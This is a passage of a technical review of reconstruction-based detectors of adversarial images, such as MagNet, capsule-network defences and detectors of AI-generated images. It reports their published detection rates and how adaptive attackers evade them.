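An attacker picks a change that the classifier is unusually sensitive to, whereas pixel error depends only on the size of the change. For example, a classifier might choose between "cat" and "dog" by multiplying each of an image's 3,072 values by either 0.1 or −0.1 and adding the results. If the total is g, the probability of "cat" is 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵍ), so a picture of a cat with g = 1.2 gets a probability of 76.9%.

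As in the earlier example of a faint attack, an autoencoder rebuilds the picture with a typical error of 0.05 per value. These errors are unrelated to the classifier's weights, so they mostly cancel out. They shift g by only about

0.05 × 0.1 × √3072 = 0.28

The attacker changes each value by just 2/256, but always in the direction that lowers g. Those changes all add up, and shift g by

(2/256) × 0.1 × 3072 = 2.4

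The total is now −1.2, so the classifier outputs "dog". Per value, the attacker's change is about a sixth the size of the autoencoder's error, but it affects the classifier nearly nine times as much.

Meng and Chen compare the two sets of probabilities, P and Q, with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2

It is zero when P and Q are identical and at most ln 2, or about 0.69. Suppose the autoencoder removes the attacker's change completely, and its ordinary errors lower g by 0.28:

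| Picture | Pixel error | "Cat" before rebuilding | "Cat" after rebuilding | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.77 | 76.9% | 71.5% | 0.002 |
| Attacked | 2.80 | 23.1% | 71.5% | 0.12 |

The attack raises the pixel error by about 1% and the divergence more than sixtyfold.

This works only if reconstruction undoes the attack. An autoencoder that copies its input too faithfully also copies the attacker's change, so the classifier gives the same wrong answer for the input and its reconstruction. This can also happen when the attack is so strong that the classifier still gives the wrong answer after reconstruction removes most of the change.

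Very confident predictions are another problem, because the divergence can be tiny even when g changes a lot. If rebuilding lowers g from 20 to 10, both probabilities are nearly 100% and the divergence is only about 0.00002. Meng and Chen therefore divide the classifier's raw outputs by a "temperature" T before computing the probabilities. With T = 10, the probabilities become 88.1% and 73.1%, and the divergence rises to 0.018. Low temperatures worked better on low-confidence attacks and high temperatures on high-confidence ones. MagNet's two prediction detectors use temperatures of 10 and 40.

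### An attack too small for one score and too strong for the other

Feature squeezing compares predictions without an autoencoder, by smoothing the image or reducing its number of colour levels. Aldahdooh and colleagues tested it on the same CIFAR-10 attacks as MagNet's pixel-error detectors:

| Attack | Caught by pixel error | Caught by feature squeezing |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, L2, strength 0.25 | 0.6% | 73.6% |
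| PGD, L∞, 8 levels | 0.6% | 8.2% |
| PGD, L∞, 16 levels | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| FGSM, 16 levels | 3.1% | 35.3% |
| FGSM, 32 levels | 100% | 32.8% |
| Normal images (false alarms) | 0.8% | 5.1% |

Feature squeezing catches most images from the faintest attack in the table, which pixel error misses entirely. But PGD at 16 levels gets past both, because the change is too small for pixel error to detect and too strong for mild smoothing to undo. MagNet's dip has the same cause but is far less severe.

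### Training the autoencoder to preserve predictions

Vacanti and Van Looveren (2020), in *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions*, also use the comparison of predictions to train the autoencoder. If M(x) stands for the classifier's probabilities for image x, and AE(x) for the rebuilt image, the loss is

KL( M(x) ‖ M(AE(x)) ) = Σ M(x) · ln( M(x) / M(AE(x)) )

where the sum runs over the classes. Training leaves the classifier unchanged and needs neither labels nor attacked images. The loss has no pixel term, so the rebuilt image need not resemble the original, and on CIFAR-10 it looks like noise to a person. The same divergence then serves as the detection score.

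On CIFAR-10, this score had an AUROC of 93.0% on CW and 88.8% on SLIDE, an attack that concentrates its changes on the most influential pixels. It reached 99.9% for both attacks on MNIST and about 98.4% on Fashion-MNIST.

Vacanti and Van Looveren also used the rebuilt image to recover the right label. Their main CIFAR-10 classifier correctly labeled 93.2% of normal images and none of the CW images. It correctly labeled 80.5% of the CW images after they were rebuilt, compared with 16.5% when the same kind of autoencoder was trained on pixel error. They argue that an autoencoder trained on pixel error copies the attacked image closely and so preserves the attack.

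Their figures suggest instead that the rebuilt images were probably too blurry for the classifier to recognise, whether or not the originals had been attacked. The pixel-trained autoencoder gave between 16.2% and 16.6% on every attack, including FGSM at three very different strengths. If the attacks were surviving reconstruction, their strength should have affected the result. A code of 40 numbers also has little room for faint noise. MagNet's autoencoder was also trained on pixels, but it kept far more detail, enough for the classifier to correctly identify most CW images after reconstruction.

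The 80.5% figure also depends on the system rebuilding every attacked image, but in practice it rebuilds only the images it flags. *Adversarial AE detection and correction on CIFAR-10*, a worked example from the researchers' software library, Alibi Detect, sets the threshold so that 5% of normal images exceed it. On a batch of 1,600 normal images and 400 CW images, overall accuracy rose from 73.8% to 82.05%, a gain of 165 images. If the number of right answers on normal images stayed the same, the correction fixed only 41% of the attacked images. Even if it caused a wrong answer on every flagged normal image (about 80), it fixed only about 61% of the attacked ones.

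### Rebuilding from the classifier's own features

MagNet's encoder is separate from the classifier, so an attack on the classifier may not disturb it much. *DAFAR* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2021) instead attaches a decoder to the classifier's own feature layers. An attack has to disturb those features to change the label, and the decoder then rebuilds the image from the disturbed features. A nearly invisible change to the image can therefore cause a large pixel error.

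Like the detector that Chen and colleagues tried on stop signs, DAFAR has a second autoencoder. Its input is the difference between the image and its reconstruction, and it learns what these differences look like for normal images. The second autoencoder's reconstruction error is the final score, so DAFAR can respond to an unusual pattern of errors even if their total size is ordinary.

Liu, Yi and colleagues report that DAFAR caught every FGSM attack on MNIST with a false-alarm rate of 0.16%. On CIFAR-10, with a false-alarm rate of 3.49%, it caught every FGSM image for most attack strengths but did worse at very low strengths, where the reconstruction errors of normal and attacked images overlap. They suggest adding an image filter to handle the faint attacks that the detector misses. MagNet divides the task in much the same way.

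They claim that attacks disturb the features more than random noise does, and their evidence comes from MNIST. FGSM moved the features by an average distance of 102.6, PGD by 96.4 and random noise of supposedly equal strength by 63.3. But the attacks could change each pixel by up to 30% of the full brightness range, so these results are weak evidence about faint attacks.

DAFAR may also reduce the classifier's accuracy. Its classifier, trained together with the decoder, correctly labeled 86.2% of normal CIFAR-10 images. A classifier with nearly the same layers reached 90.6% in Meng and Chen's work. Other differences in training could explain the gap, so a fair test would compare the same classifier trained with and without the decoder.

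### Combining pixel error and prediction change

*Nowhere to Hide* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) presents AEAE, a lightweight detector that uses one small autoencoder to compute both scores: an image's pixel error and the divergence between the classifier's predictions before and after reconstruction. An isolation forest then checks whether the pair of scores is unusual. The forest is a collection of trees that split the data at random, and it flags a pair as suspicious if few splits are enough to separate it from the rest. The researchers trained the forest on pairs from 400 normal images.

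Their attacks on CIFAR-10 show why both pixel error and prediction change are useful. The autoencoder's mean squared error on normal images was 0.00051, which corresponds to an L2 distance of about 1.25 per image. PGD with a limit of 0.1 changed the images by an average L2 distance of 3.80, while CW at confidence 1.5 changed them by only 0.16. If the autoencoder removed the whole change, PGD would raise the L2 distance between input and reconstruction to about 4.0, while CW would raise it by less than 1%. In the researchers' plots, pixel error separates the PGD images from normal ones, and prediction change separates most of the CW images.

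AEAE caught all the FGSM, PGD and BIM images on CIFAR-10, 83% of the DeepFool images and 79% to 85% of the CW images. It also flagged 10% of normal images, and each test used only 100 normal images.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues compare AEAE's average detection rate of 95.6% with 7.2% for MagNet. The MagNet figures are identical to those of Aldahdooh and colleagues, so they cover only its pixel-error detectors, at a false-alarm rate of 0.8% instead of 10%. The comparison doesn't show how AEAE would compare with MagNet's full set of detectors.

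### Larger images and newer detectors

On larger images the results are much weaker. The 1.2% that MagNet's error detectors caught on TinyImageNet is hardly more than their false-alarm rate of 0.9%. On ImageNet, AEAE caught 82% of attacks on average, but its precision was only 71%, and each test had just 50 normal images. From the precision and detection rates for each attack, it is possible to work out the false alarms:

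| Attack on ImageNet | Attacked images caught | Normal images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, limit 0.2 | 100% | 28% |
| BIM, limit 0.2 | 66% | 28% |
| CW, confidence 0 | 84% | 46% |
| CW, confidence 1.5 | 60% | 46% |

The 60% in the last row is a poor result, because a detector that flagged 46% of all images at random would catch 46% of attacks. This may be partly because AEAE uses a cruder comparison on ImageNet, recording only whether the predicted label changed.

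MagNet remains a common baseline. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) compares its method with MagNet, feature squeezing and four other detectors. But poor results for MagNet on large images may be partly due to the autoencoder used. *PASA* (2024) reused MagNet's CIFAR-10 autoencoder design for ImageNet because Meng and Chen had never tested one on that dataset.

Some newer systems use reconstruction differently. *MedFedPure* (2025) hides patches of medical images, fills them in with an autoencoder, and sends the images with the largest reconstruction errors to a diffusion model that tries to remove the attack. Because it selects a fixed percentage of each dataset, it needs no error threshold, but it flags the same share of images even when there is no attack.

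*MirrorCheck* (2024) protects models that describe images in words. It gives the model's caption to an image generator and compares the features of the generated picture with those of the original. If an attack makes the model describe a dog as a bus, the generator draws a bus. Like MagNet's prediction detector, MirrorCheck looks for the attack's effect on the model's answer.

Other recent detectors don't rely on reconstruction error. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) uses autoencoders to find features that respond to attacks. It sets its threshold on clean images but needs attacked images to choose the features, a requirement MagNet was designed to avoid. *USAD* (2026) tests a batch of images together, so that small irregularities can add up. With batches of 50 CIFAR-10 images, it detected 74.8% of batches attacked with AutoAttack,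 a standard set of strong attacks, when changes were limited to one brightness level, and 99.8% when the limit was two. These attacks are far fainter than any that pixel error caught on CIFAR-10, but the test doesn't identify which images in the batch were changed.

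## What happens when the attacker knows the detector?

An attacker who knows how a reconstruction-error detector works can usually get past it by changing the image a little more. Detectors built on capsule networks resist better, and some of the images that get past them do look like the wrong class, but they still miss many attacks on colour images. Most scores with a latent-space penalty were not tested against an attacker who knows the detector in the papers that introduced them.

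### Three levels of knowledge

Meng and Chen distinguish three attackers, all of whom know everything about the classifier:

| Attacker | Knows the detector's design and training data | Knows the detector's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | No | No |
| Gray-box | Yes | No |
| White-box | Yes | Yes |

Keeping the detector's weights secret may not protect it, because an attacker with gray-box knowledge can train a copy. An image that fools one network often fools another trained for the same task, a property known as transferability.

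Other researchers use the terms differently. In the capsule experiments below, a "black-box" attacker knows the network's design and trains a substitute, so this attacker is closer to the gray-box attacker in the table.

### Why a detector is only one more constraint

Without a detector, the attacker needs a small change δ that makes the classifier give a wrong label. A detector with threshold t adds one condition, that the reconstruction error E(x + δ) is at most t. The autoencoder is a neural network, so the attacker can compute how each pixel affects E, just as for the classifier, and search for a δ that meets both conditions.

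The cat-and-dog classifier from the previous section multiplies each of 3,072 values by 0.1 or −0.1 and adds the results. The attacker needs to shift the total by 2.4. Without a detector, a change with an L2 length of 0.43 is enough. Suppose the detector is a linear autoencoder with a 256-number code. It rebuilds any change along 256 directions perfectly and removes changes in all the others. If the attacker changes the image only along the 256 directions that the autoencoder rebuilds, the reconstruction error doesn't rise.

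If the classifier's weights are unrelated to the autoencoder, those directions contain about 256/3072, or a twelfth, of the weights' squared length. The attacker then needs a change √12 times as long, which gives a length of about 1.5. Spread over the whole image, that change is still only about seven out of 256 brightness levels per value. A reformer doesn't help either, because the autoencoder copies the change.

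If the classifier responded only to changes that alter what the picture shows, an attacker who kept the reconstruction error low would have to make a picture of a cat look something like a dog to fool it.

### MagNet's secret autoencoder

MagNet defends against a gray-box attacker by choosing its autoencoder at random. Meng and Chen trained eight autoencoders for CIFAR-10, with a loss term that penalized similarity among them. The test of the reformer alone in the previous section comes from this experiment, which left out the detectors because the original CW attack handles only one network.

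Accuracy was practically 0% when the attacker guessed the right autoencoder and about 92.5% when the guess was wrong. With a random choice among the eight, it was about 81%, roughly the 80.9% (7/8 of 92.5%) expected if the attacker guesses right one time in eight.

So the defence depends on the attacker targeting a single autoencoder. Meng and Chen acknowledge this when they assume that nobody can feasibly mislead all the possible autoencoders at once.

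Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, showed that this assumption was wrong. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own and looked for changes that fooled all of them. The resulting images also fooled the defender's autoencoders, which they had not used in the search:

| Dataset | Success against MagNet | Mean L2 change, no defence | Mean L2 change, MagNet |
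|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 1.64 | 2.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.30 | 0.45 |

MagNet forced the attacker to change the image 37% more on MNIST and 50% more on CIFAR-10. But the change on CIFAR-10 was still tiny, at a distance of 0.45, equivalent to about two brightness levels per color value. The attacks also had to produce a randomly chosen wrong label, which is harder than producing any wrong label. Carlini and Wagner didn't tune their settings, so even smaller changes would probably be enough.

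One reservation is that they had to rebuild the CIFAR-10 defence from its description, because the released code didn't include it. For MNIST they used Meng and Chen's code.

They also attacked APE-GAN, a similar defence that trains a network to clean attacked images, and succeeded every time. The network was supposed to move each image back to the data manifold, but the attack made it move the images further from the originals, raising the mean distortion from 4.3 to 5.8.

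### An attack that did not need to know

*On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) shows that an attacker can get past MagNet without knowing it exists. The attack, EAD, adds the L1 norm of the perturbation to the objective of the CW attack. This removes changes to pixels that matter little, so the perturbation is concentrated in fewer pixels.

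At the best settings, about 90% of the EAD images got through on MNIST and 80% on CIFAR-10, compared with 10% and 52% for CW. One possible reason is that the CIFAR-10 autoencoder had learned to remove faint noise spread over the whole image, rather than a few strong changes. But EAD's changes were also larger by L2 distance. On CIFAR-10, the most successful version averaged 0.81, compared with 0.13 for CW.

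These figures probably make MagNet look worse than it was. Lu and colleagues trained their own version and couldn't reproduce the published results. CW got 52% of its CIFAR-10 images past their version, while Meng and Chen reported less than 20% at every confidence setting. But EAD and CW were tested on the same version of MagNet, so a badly trained autoencoder can't easily explain the gap between them.

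The researchers also strengthened MagNet and report that the EAD attack still worked against it. One change, adding prediction detectors on MNIST, lowered accuracy on normal images from 99.1% to 97.8%.

Other kinds of detectors had the same problem as autoencoders. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten detection methods and found that many failed even against attackers who did not try to evade them. It concluded that researchers had mistakenly believed certain properties to be intrinsic to adversarial examples.

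### Rebuilding the image as the predicted class

The strongest defense against these attacks makes the reconstruction depend on the label the classifier predicts. If an attacker alters a 4 so that the classifier labels it a 3, the detector reconstructs the image as a 3. The result won't look much like the input unless the attacker has made the input look like a 3.

*DARCCC* (Frosst, Sabour and Hinton, 2018) builds reconstruction-based detection into a capsule network. A capsule is a group of units whose output is a vector. The vector's length indicates whether something is present, and its direction describes that thing's attributes, such as pose. The last layer has one capsule for each class, and the decoder receives only the capsule of the predicted class.

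Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*, compared this network with an ordinary convolutional network whose decoder receives all the features of a late layer. They set the threshold at 5% false alarms and attacked both networks with PGD, first ignoring the detector and then trying to keep the reconstruction error low as well. The table gives the share of all attempts that both produced the chosen wrong label and escaped detection:

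| Dataset | Capsules, detector ignored | Capsules, detector known | Ordinary, detector ignored | Ordinary, detector known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0% | 33.7% | 0% | 71.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10% | 29.8% | 19% | 88.4% |
| SVHN | 46% | 79.2% | 86% | 99.3% |

Knowing the detector helps the attacker in every row. On MNIST, a detector that caught every successful PGD attack misses a third or more of all attempts when the attacker knows how it works. The capsule network resists these attacks better, partly because trying to evade the detector makes an attack less likely to produce the chosen label. On MNIST, the share of attempts that produced that label, detected or not, fell from 86% to 51%.

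On SVHN the defence is weak even before the attacker adapts. In Qin and colleagues' full results, 90% of the images from the CW attack, which were made without regard to the detector, got through. When the attacker knew the detector and accepted any wrong label, 97.5% of the PGD images got through. The SVHN attacks could change each pixel value by a lot, up to about 25 levels out of 255, so attacks with smaller changes might succeed less often.

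Most of the advantage seems to come from combining capsules with rebuilding the image from the predicted class. An ordinary network with the same kind of decoder missed 68.1% of the detector-aware attacks on MNIST and 97.9% on SVHN, only slightly fewer than the ordinary network in the table.

The same trained networks also flagged digits that were damaged but not attacked. The capsule network mislabelled 92% of low-contrast digits but flagged every one it mislabelled. The ordinary network mislabelled 73% and failed to flag about two-thirds of those. Researchers have rarely tested one trained detector on both attacked images and other unfamiliar images, as they did here, although damaged digits are a narrow kind of unfamiliar image.

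### Attacks that become the other class

Qin and colleagues argue that some of the images the detector misses should not count as failures. On SVHN, many of the missed images that were meant to be classified as 0 had come to look like a 0. On Fashion-MNIST, the attacks succeeded mainly between similar classes. An attacker could get an ankle boot classified as a sandal or a sneaker but hardly anything else, and a shirt as a T-shirt, a pullover, a dress or a coat. An attacker gains little if getting the label "sneaker" requires submitting something like a sneaker.

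Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2020), in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks*, tried to make this happen more often. They trained the network so that its reconstruction would receive the same label as the input, and then flagged an image if it failed any of three checks:

- The reconstruction error is below a threshold.
- The predicted class gives a lower error than any other class.
- The classifier gives the reconstruction the same label as the image.

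They then showed people the SVHN images that had fooled the network and escaped all three checks. When the attacker had worked from a substitute network, people gave 69.7% of the images the attacker's label. For an ordinary network without the defence, the figure was 14.3%. (Five people labelled each image, and the description leaves unclear whether the percentages exclude images on which they disagreed.)

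The share was lower when the attacker had full knowledge of the network. On CIFAR-10, even changes of up to 25 levels didn't reliably make the attacked images resemble the target class, though they did make them harder to recognise.

As a plain detector, the system did much better than its competitors on CIFAR-10. With changes limited to 8 levels and a 5% false-alarm rate, 28.9% of the detector-aware attacks fooled the classifier and escaped detection, compared with about 98% for two detectors that don't use reconstruction. But much of this advantage comes from the classifier, which gave the attacker's chosen label in only 46.8% of attempts. In the tests of the other two detectors, nearly every attempt fooled the classifier. About 62% of the images that fooled the system's classifier also escaped its detectors.

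The researchers designed this attack themselves, and a better one may exist. For example, they gave zero weight to defeating the second check because targeting it made the attack worse overall.

The method may also be hard to extend to larger photographs. Pixel distance measures similarity poorly in those images, and a capsule for "dog" need not encode the garden behind the dog. The 2020 network has separate background capsules, but Qin and colleagues tested it only on SVHN and CIFAR-10.

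### Why detection is not much easier than classification

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves a limit on how much easier it can be to detect attacked images than to label them correctly. Researchers often turn to detection because it looks easier.

The theorem concerns a classifier that can also reject images. Such a system is robust on an image at distance ε if it labels the unmodified image correctly and, for every change of size ε or less, either rejects the changed image or still labels it correctly. If a system is robust on 90% of images at distance ε, one can construct a classifier that never rejects an image and is robust on at least 90% of images at distance ε/2.

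The constructed classifier works like this:

1. If the original system accepts the image, use its label.
2. If the system rejects the image, search within a distance of ε/2 for an image that it accepts, and use that label.

Suppose an attacker has moved a normal image by at most ε/2. A search within ε/2 of the attacked image must find an image that the system accepts, because the normal image is in range and the system accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the normal image, and the system correctly labels every image it accepts within that distance. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

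The search in step 2 is usually far too slow to run on a neural network, so the theorem doesn't provide a practical classifier. It is still useful for checking published results, because nobody knows how to use extra computing time to make classifiers much more robust. Tramèr examined 14 detection methods and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than the best known at the time. The main reason was that most of the papers had tested only fixed attacks, while robustness requires withstanding every change within the distance.

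MagNet was not among the 14, but its figures lead to the same result. On CIFAR-10, it correctly handled 86.8% of normal images and 99.9% of images under one iterative attack that changed each value by up to 0.025. If that attack were the worst possible, MagNet would be robust on at least 86.7% of images, which would imply a classifier equally robust to changes half as large, about 3.2 levels out of 255. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison was robust on 85% of images at 2 levels and 79% at 4. Carlini and Wagner's attack explains the discrepancy.

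The 2020 capsule system's claim is also believable by this check. It mislabelled 7.4% of normal CIFAR-10 images, wrongly flagged 5% and let 28.9% of attacks through, which leaves at least 58.7% of images with none of these failures. That is well below the 79% that a classifier had achieved at half the distance. The true figure is probably lower, because these attacks had to produce one particular wrong label, which is harder than producing any wrong label.

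The theorem has other limits besides the slow search. It applies only to distances that obey the triangle inequality, which the size of a sticker placed on an object does not. It doesn't cover out-of-distribution images, because they are not small changes to normal ones. It also can't be used to check results reported only as AUROC, such as Osada and colleagues' results for PRE, because AUROC doesn't give the misses and false alarms at any one threshold.

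### When the attacker wants a larger error

Detectors of AI-generated images look for low reconstruction error instead of high. Many image generators contain an autoencoder that rebuilds the generator's own pictures better than it rebuilds photographs, so a low error suggests that an image is generated. An attacker who wants a generated picture to pass as a photograph has to raise the error. This is easier than evading MagNet, because the attacker does not also have to change a classifier's label.

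Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, tested three such detectors, including AEROBLADE, on 300 generated images and 100 photographs. Pixel changes of three or four levels out of 255 were generally enough to push AUROC to 50% or below. The attacks also worked when the detector used a different generator's autoencoder, and light compression or blurring restored little of the lost performance.

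One attack pushed the image's latent code away from its original position, and the other directly increased the perceptual distance between the image and its reconstruction. The second attack was more effective but more visible.

One result on latent-space penalties comes from RDD, the newest of the three detectors, which has an optional second score that measures how well a diffusion model can remove noise from the latent code. On 100 unaltered images, this score was close to guessing. It improved as the attacks got stronger, because they moved the codes away from the kind the diffusion model was trained on. The improvement was large for the attack on the code and much smaller for the attack on the reconstruction. Neither attack tried to keep the second score normal, so the test doesn't show that the score would work against an attacker who did.

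In *Fragile Reconstruction*, Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026) attacked detectors from the same family with full knowledge of them. Changes of up to 8 levels cut accuracy to almost 0% for all three detectors and all four generators. When the attacker knew neither the detection method nor the generator that made the detector's training images, accuracy was about 50%, the same as guessing. In those cases the detector tended to put every image in the same class, which makes it useless but doesn't guarantee that a generated image will pass as real.

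The researchers also tried two standard defences. Cleaning images with a diffusion model before detection removed the faint differences that the detectors rely on, and accuracy on unattacked images fell to between 51% and 63%. Training on attacked images failed for DIRE, which classifies the pixel differences between an image and its diffusion reconstruction, and it never got more than 3.4% of attacked images right. The same training worked much better for a detector that measures errors in the latent code, with accuracy under attack between 23% and 90% depending on the generator.

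Jiang, Yi and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the signal. The attack changed DIRE's pixel differences by about 90% of their original size, and the latent errors by less. This result contradicts *Robustness in AI-Generated Detection* (2025), which recommends DIRE because its many reconstruction steps are supposed to weaken an attack. The papers may disagree because the 2026 study optimized its attack through the whole reconstruction process.

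### Scores without an adaptive test

Most of the scores that use a latent code have not been tested against an attacker who knows the detector. The tests of PRE and of Chen and colleagues' two-autoencoder design used attacks that targeted only the classifier. The papers that introduced the combined Mahalanobis score, DDPM-OOD and DUO tested no attacks.

Adding Mahalanobis distance to reconstruction error gives the attacker a second condition to meet, but both are differentiable, so the attacker could use gradients to lower them together. The distance also grows little in directions where normal codes vary a lot, so the attacker could make large changes to the code in those directions.

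The length penalty in PRE looks easy for an attacker to satisfy. It constrains only one number, computed from a code of 3,072 values, and the faintest CW attack left that number almost normal even though the attack was not designed to control it.

PRE's other component, the flow's rounding error, may be harder to control. It is always zero in exact arithmetic, so its gradient might be of little use to an attacker. However, Qin and colleagues point out that many defences that seemed robust only because they obscured their gradients later failed. Behrmann and colleagues also managed to steer a flow's reconstruction error with PGD, but they were trying to make it explode. An attacker would need to keep it small, and whether that is equally possible is an open question.

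Using many steps doesn't give diffusion models much protection, because Jiang, Yi and colleagues computed gradients through a complete multi-step reconstruction with a method whose memory use doesn't grow with the number of steps. The random noise in DDPM-OOD and DUO would make an attack less predictable, but an attacker could search for changes that work on average over many samples of noise. An attack on these detectors might also start from an unfamiliar image and try to make it look normal, which could take a much larger change than the few brightness levels that defeated the detectors of AI-generated images.
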